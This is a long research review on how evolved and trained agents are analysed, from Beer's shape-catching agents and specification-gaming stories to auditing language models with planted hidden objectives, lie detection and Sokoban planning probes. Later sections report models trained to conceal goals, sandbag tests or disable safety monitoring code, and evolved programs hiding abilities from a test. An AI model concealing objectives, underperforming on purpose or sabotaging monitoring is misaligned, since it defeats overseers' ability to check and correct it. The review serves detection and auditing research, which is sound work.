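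Each sensor has its own neuron. These seven neurons feed five intermediate neurons, which also feed one another, and the five feed two motor neurons. The difference in activity between the motor neurons moves the agent. Every neuron obeys the same equation:

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(yⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here yᵢ is the activity of neuron i, and τᵢ sets how slowly it changes. The term −yᵢ makes the activity fade when nothing is coming in. The sum is the total input from other neurons, where wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. The bias θⱼ sets how active neuron j must be before its output rises, and the gain gⱼ sets how steeply it rises. The function σ keeps that output between 0 and 1, and Iᵢ is the reading from a sensor, if the neuron has one.

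A single neuron of this kind can act as a memory. Suppose it excites itself with a connection strength of 8, has a bias of −4 and a gain of 1, and receives no other input. Its activity settles at about 0.17 if it starts below 4, and at about 7.83 if it starts above 4. A brief input that pushes it past 4 will therefore go on affecting the agent long after the input ends, so the same sensor readings can produce different movements depending on what happened earlier. When five neurons influence one another, the agent's movements become very hard to work out from the equation.

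Fitzpatrick evolved his own agents to Beer's specification. He used a population of 100 sets of connection strengths and other parameters, and scored each set on how well its agent caught circles and avoided diamonds. After several thousand generations, he had an agent that did both reliably. It first moved towards every object, then stayed underneath the circles and moved away from the diamonds.

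### What the agent was measuring

Beer had suggested that his agents might distinguish smooth objects from pointy ones. Fitzpatrick noticed that the diamonds were also wider. With sides of 30, they measured 30√2, or about 42.4, from corner to corner, while the circles were 30 across. His agent avoided a circle enlarged to 42.4 and caught a diamond shrunk to a width of 30. Every agent he evolved to Beer's specification relied on width in some way. He also tried to evolve one that couldn't use width, but the best result wasn't very reliable.

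To find out how the agent measured width, Fitzpatrick let one sensor at a time respond as if the object had the other shape. Only two of the seven sensors made much difference. For an object that started on the right, these were the rightmost sensor and the one just left of centre. As the agent moved under a diamond, the periods when the two sensors were active overlapped, whereas under a circle there was a gap between those periods. By artificially changing the length of the gap, he could produce anything from full attraction to full repulsion.

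Looking inside the network was less helpful at first, because the activity of all five intermediate neurons correlated with the object's width. This was expected, since every sensor feeds every one of them. Fitzpatrick then narrowed the five down to two by nudging each neuron's activity at different moments during a fall. Three recovered no matter when he nudged them. For the other two, a nudge during one short period was enough to make the agent treat a diamond as a circle.

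### Seven years of questions

When Beer first described the task in 1996, he ended by asking whether such an agent contained a circle detector or a diamond detector, and whether it represented anything at all. He published a full analysis of one agent seven years later, in 2003. That is a long time for a network of 14 neurons whose every parameter he knew, even though he did plenty of other work in between.

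*Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary by the philosopher Andy Clark, describes that analysis. Beer treated the network, the body and the falling object as a single dynamical system, a set of quantities whose current values determine how they will all change next. One of his most useful plots had axes for the object's height, its horizontal distance from the agent and the output of one neuron. Clark quotes Beer's conclusion that the network by itself "does not 'know' the difference between circles and diamonds". The distinction arises only while the network is moving a body beneath a falling object. *The implications of embodiment for behavior and cognition* (2012) adds that Beer found no clear neural correlate of either shape. Fitzpatrick's agent had correlates everywhere, but it too had no single neuron that served as a detector.

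Clark admired the analysis but doubted that it would scale up. A child playing the same game might realise that she was moving the wrong way but be unable to stop in time, whereas Beer's agent has no judgement separate from what it does. Clark suspected that in systems which really do know circles from diamonds, researchers would find inner states that stand for them. The partial map of the maze that a probe found in GPT-OSS-20B would fit his suspicion if the model uses it. Brancazio and Meyer (2023) are more favourable to Beer, and argue in *Minimal model explanations of cognition* that his models can correct mistaken ideas about what a behaviour requires, since people had expected some of the behaviours he modelled to depend on internal representations.

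Later researchers also used information theory to measure how much one quantity reveals about another. Beer, in *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, treats information theory and dynamical systems theory as two mathematical ways to examine the same system, each giving a different kind of explanation. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) uses a variant of Beer's task to measure representation, defined as the information an agent's internal states contain about the world beyond what is in its current sensor readings. *Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks Reveals Task-Specific Clusters* (2017) uses transfer entropy to measure how much one neuron's past helps to predict another's future in many evolved networks that catch circles and avoid lines. The patterns of influence between neurons clustered by task.

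Analysing evolved agents is still slow, even with better mathematics. Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo (2023), in *The Dynamics of Social Interaction Among Evolved Model Agents*, evolved pairs of agents that had to find each other and stay in contact, and obtained 26 circuits that did this reliably. Although they had built the agents themselves, they then had to replace the agents' on-off sensor with a graded one to analyse them properly. The graded sensor made it easier to calculate how the system's long-run behaviour changes as the input changes.

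### A circuit that its maker couldn't fully explain

Beer's simulated agents contained only what their equations specified. In 1996, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a physical chip whose connections a computer could rewrite. He used a block of 10 by 10 cells and scored each design on how well it distinguished a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He gave the circuit no clock, the regular pulse that synchronises the parts of an ordinary digital circuit. After a few thousand generations, it distinguished the tones almost perfectly.

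Thompson then disabled cells one at a time to find out which mattered. Most did not, but some affected the result even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. They presumably acted through a physical property that the chip's designers had tried to make irrelevant, perhaps the shared power supply. The same design worked less well when he loaded it into a different part of the chip.

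Fitzpatrick could find the two important neurons because he knew every way one neuron could affect another. Thompson had the complete wiring diagram, but the circuit was also using something the diagram left out. Missing such a factor is a worse problem when analysing an evolved agent than having many neurons to study.

### Scoring well without doing the task

Selection can also favour solutions that exploit something the experimenter overlooked in the score. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers in their field for such stories, received 90, and published 32. They sorted these into four groups: scores that rewarded the wrong thing, programs that exploited unknown bugs, solutions better than anyone expected, and solutions that resembled ones found in nature.

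Karl Sims, for example, wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them on their average speed over the ground. Selection favoured tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because falling from a height is fast. He prevented this by letting each creature topple and settle before measuring its speed.

Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied faster than its parent. The programs evolved to pass the test by not copying themselves when they received inputs that occurred only there. When he made the test inputs resemble the ordinary ones, programs evolved that used their faster methods only some of the time, at random, so some of them still passed.

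Ofria's programs hid an ability from a test, which Arghal and colleagues fear an AI system might also do. Yet the programs had nothing that most people would call a goal. Programs that passed the test could leave descendants, so whatever helped them pass became common.

We can't estimate how often this happens from the collection, because Lehman and colleagues chose the best stories and invited only people who had one. They also admit that surprise is subjective, and that readers who know the outcome may find it obvious. But a single case is enough to show that someone can define a score, see it rise, and be wrong about what the agents are doing.

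### Agents nobody gave a body

Beer and Sims both decided in advance what was part of the agent. In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could form without a predefined boundary. They used Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life in which each cell has a value between 0 and 1. At every step, each cell takes a weighted sum of its surroundings, converts the sum into an amount of growth or decay, and adds that to its own value. Every cell follows the same ten rules of this kind, which have 132 parameters in total.

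Moving patterns are rare in Lenia because cells at the front of the pattern have to grow exactly as fast as those at the back die. Hamon and colleagues searched for them with a program that worked in stages. At each stage, it chose a target position slightly further away than earlier patterns had reached and took the rules that had come closest to it. It ran these rules for 50 steps, then adjusted both the rules and the starting pattern to make the final grid look more like a disc at the target. Once the targets were far enough away, randomly placed obstacles in the path destroyed any part of a pattern that touched them.

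Ten repetitions of this staged search returned 1,600 sets of parameters, of which 486 produced moving agents. A random search with the same number of simulations found 30. Hamon and colleagues then ran each moving agent 50 times among 24 obstacles, for 2,000 steps per run. An agent survived if it remained a single pattern that had neither faded nor spread across the grid. Of the moving agents from the staged search, 261 (54%) survived more than 95% of their runs, compared with 20 (67%) from the random search. The staged search was therefore mainly better at finding moving agents, though it also found faster ones. Many of its 486 moving agents came from early stages without obstacles, and a separate comparison showed that training with obstacles did make agents more robust.

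The best agents also survived conditions that the search never included. They coped with noise, with cells that updated at random times, and with being made larger or smaller, though many died when obstacles moved quickly. Some pairs of agents stayed separate when they met, others travelled together, and a few collisions produced a third agent.

Nobody designed the agents' bodies or sensors, but Hamon and colleagues selected for the ability to cross an area of obstacles intact. They used target positions only in the calculation that adjusted the rules, and didn't mark them on the grid. A finished agent therefore keeps moving, without heading for its target or stopping there, so anyone who inferred its goal from the score would be wrong.

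How these agents steer is only partly explained. They can detect an obstacle only through the damage it does to them. When Hamon and colleagues cut away part of an agent, it changed direction, which suggests that a change in shape makes it turn. They describe the cells as sensing, communicating and deciding, but acknowledge that several of their analyses are subjective and that future work should apply formal definitions of agency.

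### Sixty thousand agents without a score

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) at Harvard's Kempner Institute dropped the score altogether. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, they built grid worlds where agents need water, energy and a material called biomass. An agent with enough of all three can produce a copy of itself with small random changes to its neural network, and networks change in no other way. Each network has between 10,000 and 25,000 parameters and no memory. The largest worlds had more than 60,000 agents, with over a billion parameters in total.

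Bejjani and colleagues ran their main experiment on a simulated beach, with water on one side and land on the other. Agents without a compass wandered ashore, couldn't find their way back and died, leaving their biomass on land. The total biomass was fixed, so the water slowly ran out of it and the population shrank. An agent that could walk inland, eat and return to the water would then have had plenty of food. The researchers called this behaviour mining, and recorded it whenever the loose biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak. They ran each combination of world size and sensors four times, for up to two million steps.

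| World size | Starting population | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass | Average fall in biomass on land, with compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 14% |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 20% |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 45% |
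| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 58% |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 82% |

The compass matters. Agents can sense how much water and food they are carrying, so they could make the round trip without a memory by following a rule such as "go inland when full of water and back when thirsty". Results from other landscapes fit such a rule. Agents with a compass began mining in every run on an island or an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads to water, but in only two of four runs around a lake and three of four beside a channel.

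The effect of world size is harder to interpret. Bejjani and colleagues carried out 192 further runs at two sizes. At any given moment, a population in a 512 × 512 world that hadn't yet started mining was about six times as likely to start as one in a 128 × 128 world. (They write in one sentence of the main text that mining starts sooner in smaller worlds, but the statistics in their appendix indicate the opposite.) Populations in the smaller world also died out at about 25 times the rate, so some of the sixfold difference may reflect survival rather than faster discovery. Aaron Walsman, who led the project, gives a similar explanation in John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, where he says that a large population is less likely to be wiped out early on and has more time to recover. Mining also cleared a smaller share of the land in the larger worlds.

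In a separate experiment, all agents could attack and some could see a patch of 7 × 7 cells. In the 512 × 512 world, agents with vision moved less, ate more and sustained a population more than twice as large as blind agents did. They also killed 0.75 agents per attack, compared with 0.38 for blind agents, which Bejjani and colleagues take as a sign of specialised predation. In the 128 × 128 world, however, blind agents killed 0.85 per attack and agents with vision 0.78. An attack kills everything in a block of nine cells, so an agent in a crowd can kill many others without aiming, and blind agents often formed crowds. Bejjani and colleagues acknowledge that such factors make the blind agents' kill rates hard to explain.

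Walsman hopes to find out what an environment and its agents must contain for a given behaviour to appear. He can test this by removing the compass and rerunning the whole history. But mining and predation are labels for population statistics, so a researcher who wanted to know what any one agent was doing would still have to analyse its network.

### Opaque thought experiments

Ezequiel Di Paolo, Jason Noble and Seth Bullock saw this as a general weakness of the field. Their paper *Simulation Models as Opaque Thought Experiments* (2000) compares a simulation to a thought experiment, because both work out the consequences of assumptions without collecting new data about the world. A reader can follow each step of an ordinary thought experiment and see why the conclusion follows. But a simulation takes millions of steps, so its author may know that a result follows from the assumptions without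 knowing why.

Their remedy is to experiment on the simulation as if it were an unfamiliar natural system. The researcher first explores it to find patterns worth explaining. She then forms hypotheses about their causes and tests these by changing the simulation. Finally, she relates her explanation to the theory about nature that led her to build the simulation. Fitzpatrick followed roughly this course when he noticed the sensitive period, guessed that width was the cue, and altered the widths.

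Even an existence proof needs analysis, because without it we may not know which behaviour the agent has shown to be possible. Fitzpatrick's agent seemed to show that five intermediate neurons can tell smooth shapes from pointy ones, until he resized the objects and found the less impressive result that they can tell wide objects from narrow ones. Thompson's circuit proved that 100 cells can distinguish two tones without a clock, but it couldn't serve as an example of any particular mechanism until someone worked out what the disconnected cells were doing.

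### What biology has gained

Gershenson, who works in artificial life, writes that the field has considerably influenced cognitive science but has not yet had an explicit impact on biology. He suggests that living things may be too complex for the comparison, and that biologists prefer to study them directly. He also thinks biologists have absorbed some of the field's methods, as computer models have become common in their work. The larger ambition of building life is still a long way off. *A Matter of Time* points out that nobody can yet make a fully autonomous cell from scratch.

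Lehman and colleagues are more positive. They think digital evolution can help biologists, and list 16 prominent publications in support. They argue that a population of self-copying programs really does evolve, because evolution requires only copying, variation and selection. If they are right, an experimenter can learn about evolution from such a population even if the programs don't resemble any organism.

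In a 2003 *Nature* paper, Lenski, Ofria and two colleagues tested whether a complex ability can evolve by way of simpler ones. They gave programs extra processing time for performing logical operations, the most complex of which required many instructions working together. When simpler operations were also rewarded, the complex one evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When only the complex operation was rewarded, it evolved in none. Biologists can't run a comparable test on a living organ such as the eye, because they can't repeat its evolution 50 times with the intermediate stages made useless.

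## Agents with planted goals as tests of detection methods

An agent with a planted goal is useful even if it resembles nothing else, because its builder knows the goal and can check a detection method's answer against it. Webb's four-neuron robot, by contrast, could explain crickets only if crickets worked the same way.

### Finding agents in unlabelled data

Before a method can identify an agent's goal, it has to find the agent. This step is easy to overlook in a simulation because somebody has already labelled the data. An analyst who sees a column headed "player 1 position" knows that there is a player 1 and which numbers belong to it. A program from December 2025 tries to find agents without such labels. It takes a table of numbers, with a column for each variable and a row for each time step, and outputs a list of agents. To test it, its designer wrote a simulation in which several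 controllers, not much more complicated than thermostats, share an environment.

The program counts something as an agent if it has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. The formal version of this idea is a Markov blanket, which divides all the variables into four groups. Sensory variables S carry influence into the agent and active variables A carry it out. Internal variables I lie behind these, and external variables E are everything else. The boundary holds if

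P(I′, E′ | I, S, A) = P(I′ | I, S, A) × P(E′ | I, S, A)

where I′ and E′ are the values one step later. In other words, once we know the agent's present state and what is crossing its boundary, its next internal state tells us nothing more about what happens outside. Real boundaries leak, so the program tolerates a small amount of mutual information between inside and outside. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another.

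The program works in five steps:

1. It keeps only the variables that change enough to be informative.
2. It sorts these into N clusters, putting variables together if they have high mutual information.
3. It tests whether each cluster has a boundary.
4. If the tests fail, it lowers N and goes back to step 2.
5. It sorts the variables in each cluster into sensory, active and internal ones, and treats the rest as external.

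The designer knew how many agents there were, so the program's mistakes were easy to spot. The program soon merged agents that shared a resource. If two controllers draw power from the same battery, for example, each leaves less for the other, so each one's state carries information about the other and the boundary test can fail. The program's only response to a failed test is to lower N, which makes the clusters larger.

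The program also counted a group of separate solar panels as a single agent, because they all responded to sunlight in exactly the same way. If two such panels are each on half the time, they share one bit of mutual information, the most that two-state variables can share. All of it comes from the sun, but the clustering step doesn't allow for common causes, and the boundary test then confirmed the cluster. An experimenter could show that the panels are separate by shading one, but the program has only recordings, so it can't use the kind of intervention on which Kenton and colleagues base their causal definition of an agent.

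The designer came to think that both answers made sense, since agents that share resources aren't causally independent and identical panels behave as one. That may be right, but a known answer is less useful as a test if the designer revises it after seeing the result. The designer also rewrote the agents' controllers to avoid rare changes, because the program misclassified variables that seldom changed. In a real agent, the rare states may be the important ones, such as those it enters only in an emergency.

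The designer has proposed ways to measure what the agents remember and want, but hasn't implemented them. An internal variable m would count as memory if its value k steps ago still helped to predict the agent's next state, given everything else about the present:

I(m₍t−k₎ ; I₍t+1₎ | Sₜ, Aₜ, Iₜ without m)

A variable that changes slowly could also score well. The designer suggests finding goals with inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the reward function that best explains an agent's actions, favouring simple functions. So far the program has found agents in simple simulations, but nobody has tested whether it can find goals. It needs a lot of data, and the amount of computation rises steeply with the number of variables. It might also work poorly on a language model that runs on several computers and depends on human operators.

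### Hidden goals and blurred boundaries

*Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents* describes a small agent whose goals would be harder to detect. The agent moves around a flat surface and can't learn. It has several subagents, each with the goal of reaching or avoiding some place. At every step, the agent considers ten random moves and makes the one with the highest rating from any single subagent. The author wanted to illustrate ideas about human motivation and calls the work playful and highly speculative, but an agent with a known list of goals is also a good test for a goal detector.

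In the basic version, three subagents each have the goal of reaching a different green circle, and a fourth weakly avoids a red one. Reaching a green circle satisfies its subagent for a while, so the agent travels from one circle to the next. If the avoidance is made strong enough, the agent never reaches the top circle, because the route passes too close to the red one. The goal of reaching the top circle is still in the program, but a record of the places the agent visited would not reveal it.

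In another version, the agent added up its subagents' ratings instead of letting the strongest subagent win. It then settled in one spot and stayed there, although its goals were the same and only the rule for combining them had changed. A method that looks for one fixed utility function would have trouble even with the basic version, since the agent's preferences depend on which circles it has visited recently.

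In both simulations, the designer decided what was part of each agent. Some alignment researchers want test worlds where this is less clear, as in the Game of Life. *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents* mentions Botworld, a similar grid world that can represent problems such as the prisoner's dilemma. The paper describes Botworld as rather complex and proposes something closer to Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a computer's memory.

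In the proposed world, memory is a loop of slots, and an agent is a pointer to the next instruction to run. Some slots contain money, and designers try to write agents that collect it. An agent's code sits in the same memory as everything else, so another program could copy it and run the copy to predict what the agent will do. This world would be a demanding test for a method of finding agents and their goals. But a reader objected that crediting an agent with money requires someone to decide first where the agent ends, and the author worried that marking each agent's starting point might avoid the hardest problem. The design was only a sketch, and its author didn't know how a predictor could run another agent's code safely.

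### A transformer with a known program inside

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, human-readable program into weights for a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The transformer can then carry out the program without any training.

One of their programs calculates, at each position in a string, the fraction of letters so far that are x. Given the string xacx, it first marks each x as 1 and every other letter as 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiler gives the marks and the averages their own directions in the network's internal activity. One layer computes the marks, and an attention layer, which moves information between positions, computes the averages. If an interpretability tool reports anything else, the researcher knows the tool is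 wrong.

Compiled models can test whether a method recovers mechanisms, which any method that looks for goals inside a network must do, even if the model's task, such as counting letters, isn't itself a goal. Compiled models are much tidier than trained networks, which often store more quantities than they have dimensions, so the quantities overlap. Lindner and colleagues therefore used training to compress their compiled models into fewer dimensions. Compression removed quantities the models didn't need and made the less important ones overlap. A tool that works on the original models might fail on the compressed ones.

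### Auditing language models with hidden objectives

Nobody knows how to write a large language model by hand, so researchers plant goals in existing models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on chosen examples. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to please the reward model, the program that scores its answers during training, and to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). One of the techniques in that audit was a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into many separate features that people can try to name (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, *The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026). The result is encouraging,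 but it comes from four teams and one model, and the teams can't repeat the test now that they know the answer. In a later game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors could not tell just by interacting with models which ones were deliberately underperforming on tests.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

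The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
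| Prefilling: the model continues answers that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| Summaries of an automated safety test | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful setups, another language model wrote a varied set of inputs. The same tools were no better than ordinary chat when the investigator had to write the inputs itself. Honesty steering did harm because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped. On one model, the investigator found opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with prefilling, which doesn't involve looking inside the model.

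The training method affected the investigator's success rate about as much as the tools did. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the investigator was told to identify it. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often an auditor would flag a model that has no hidden behaviour. Suppose one model in 20 has a hidden behaviour, and an auditor flags 58% of those models and 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, it would correctly flag 29 and wrongly flag 190.

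Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by disabling safety monitoring code, and included two that they hadn't trained to do so as controls. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. A human researcher then had two hours to study the results, and classified all five models correctly. The chance of doing this by tossing a coin for each model is 1 in 32.

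The automated auditor's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but averaging obscured this evidence because all five models misbehaved in other ways. The saboteurs made no special effort to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that "my actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". Treutlein and colleagues therefore claim only that their audit can catch an overt saboteur.

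### Whether the goal was really planted

Researchers who try to plant a goal in a language model by fine-tuning it know only which examples they trained it on, and the model may have learned something else.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examines this problem for lie detectors. Testing a lie detector requires a model that says one thing and believes another. A model trained to say that the sky is green may now believe it, or may have learned to produce the words without believing anything. In either case the model isn't lying, so a detector that doesn't flag it is correct. The paper surveys seven families of model organisms and finds limited evidence that the models held the beliefs that their supposed lies contradicted.

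They then trained 13 models whose beliefs were visible in the reasoning written before each answer. One had learned to believe that the user was a woman. When a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model reasoned that the user was female and used the feminine form "allée". When the user asked directly about their gender, it reasoned that it should deny knowing, and did so.

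Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that used a model's internal activity or the probabilities it assigned to words. The detectors had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on ordinary models instructed to lie, but scored only 0.50 to 0.65 on the specially trained models, where guessing scores 0.5. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had picked models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

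It is hard to build a test of lie detection that doesn't favour some detector, because the builder needs a way to detect a lie to be sure that the model is lying. Lies that nobody can detect are therefore left out of the test. The problem is less serious for an auditor who only wants to catch harmful behaviour, because the builder can show that the model behaves badly without establishing what it believes.

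### From planted goals to goals nobody planted

Auditors mostly want to find goals that arise by accident during training. Researchers study such cases directly, for instance by looking for plans in networks trained to solve Sokoban puzzles, but then they have no known answer to check their findings against. Tests on planted goals are useful to auditors only if the methods that find planted goals would also find accidental ones. They might not, because fine-tuning on a single subject may store a goal in an unusually simple form.

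Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and calculated the average difference in internal activity over the first few words. They then translated this difference into words and also used it to steer the model's writing. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, these methods produced words such as "culinary" and passages about baking, even though nobody had mentioned cakes.

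An AI investigator given this information and allowed five prompts to the models identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the model organisms. An investigator with only chat access did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The method found little or no trace of the broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. Minder and colleagues suspect that narrow training leaves a model always slightly primed to discuss its one subject. Consistent with this, removing the difference made models worse at predicting their fine-tuning text, and made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data also weakened the trace, though sometimes the model learned the planted facts less well.

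Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection by planting the same habit in several ways. The habits were all harmless ones, such as believing false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often however it was planted. In the most realistic method, they worked the habit into the data for a normal stage of the original model's training. Habits planted this way were usually among the hardest to detect.

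Habits were also hard to detect in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Using one detection tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, an investigator found the habit 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% in the imitators. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with this tool, the added data made the habit harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

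Success on a typical planted goal is therefore weak evidence of success elsewhere, but failure may be more informative. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, argue that a method that fails in an easy, artificial setting is unlikely to solve the real problem. They trained 720 small models to follow hidden rules, such as when to buy a car given ten facts about it. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the others. If the model had learned to explain its rule truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as examining its internals. If it gave no explanation or a false one, tools that measured how strongly each fact affected the answer improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit, and neither did the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate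 activity into words.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, give reason to doubt Zhong and colleagues' assumption that planting a rule makes it easier to find. They planted 80 of the same rules again with a gentler training method. Zhong and colleagues' released models had lost about 14% of the original model's score for general conversation, and the new models recovered much of this loss. The logit lens tended to improve most at revealing the rule where general ability recovered most. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, those with better general knowledge tended to have habits that were easier to read with the logit lens (correlation 0.76).

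These are correlations, and they mostly concern one tool. Still, they suggest that clumsy fine-tuning can leave an obvious trace of its subject, but it can also damage the model in ways that make the planted rule harder to read. A tool that fails on a damaged model might work on an undamaged one, so success or failure on one model doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

The most direct evidence comes from using one method on both planted and unplanted behaviour. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. AI auditors given these descriptions were better at finding the root cause of misbehaviour in Marks and colleagues' model than auditors without them.

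The same method also helped to explain a behaviour that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not. The faulty data is independent evidence that the descriptions were roughly right, although switching languages is more a habit than a goal.

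Other findings are harder to check. Anthropic's summary of its work, *natural language autoencoders*, reports signs that Claude believed it was being tested on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. This difference would be expected if the method worked, but nobody can directly observe what the model believed. The method's descriptions also sometimes include plainly false details.

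When a behaviour arises by accident, researchers can sometimes confirm a discovery by tracing its cause, as they did with the Russian answers, but they can't count the behaviours they missed. Planting the behaviours makes that count possible, and tests of this kind have already exposed a weakness in the new method. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the method's performance on a set of auditing tasks at different points in its training. It improved on all of them at first, but got worse at some with further training.

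## What taking trained agents apart has shown

Researchers analysing an ordinary trained agent don't know in advance what they should find, as they would if they had planted a goal in it. Their most thorough success so far in analysing such an agent is with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game on a small walled grid. The player has to get four boxes onto four targets, and can push boxes but not pull them. A single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, so a good player has to think ahead.

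A type of network that Guez and colleagues designed in 2019 behaves rather like a planner, although nobody built it to plan. Its programmers used model-free reinforcement learning, giving it neither the rules of the game nor a procedure for searching through possible moves. It saw the board, moved and received rewards, such as 10 points for solving a level and a penalty of 0.1 for every step. Its solve rate rises by 4.7% if it sees the opening board ten times before its first move. A network that reacts without planning might also do better with more time, so behaviour alone couldn't show whether this one plans.

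The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. This makes the network's activity unusually easy to match to the game.

### Plans that a probe can read

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Each prediction has five possible values, the four directions and "never".

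A probe with just 160 adjustable weights, given only the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square, could hardly have worked out a route. Probes given the raw board instead of the network's activity did far worse, so the network itself must have been predicting where the boxes would go. When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs on the board as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

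The experimenters could also watch the routes form, with several paths growing at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels a direct route appeared first, but it turned out to be blocked and a longer one replaced it. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plans came to match its later moves more closely.

To test whether the agent acted on these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then edited the agent's activity, adding the pattern that a probe had learned for "never" on the squares of the short route and the pattern for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. With these edits in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels testing its own movement and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6% of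 levels testing box movement. Random patterns of similar strength had the same effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, on average.

### Reading the algorithm from the weights

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another network of the same design and found that individual channels hold the plan, so they didn't need probes to read it. One channel, for instance, has a high value on each square from which the agent will push a box to the right. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and classed 59 as path channels, which together record the future moves of the boxes and the agent. Of the other 37, eight pass on the next move, eight mainly mark targets, and 21 had no pattern they could identify.

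To test this classification, they erased what chosen channels had carried over from earlier at each step and let the network recompute it from a single view of the board. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also tried 37 path channels chosen at random, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%. Most of the plan is therefore in the path channels, though the other channels evidently also contribute to solving the boards.

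They then tried to change the agent's next move by editing particular channels, and compared this with editing along the directions that earlier probes had found.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass on the next move to the output | 99.7% |
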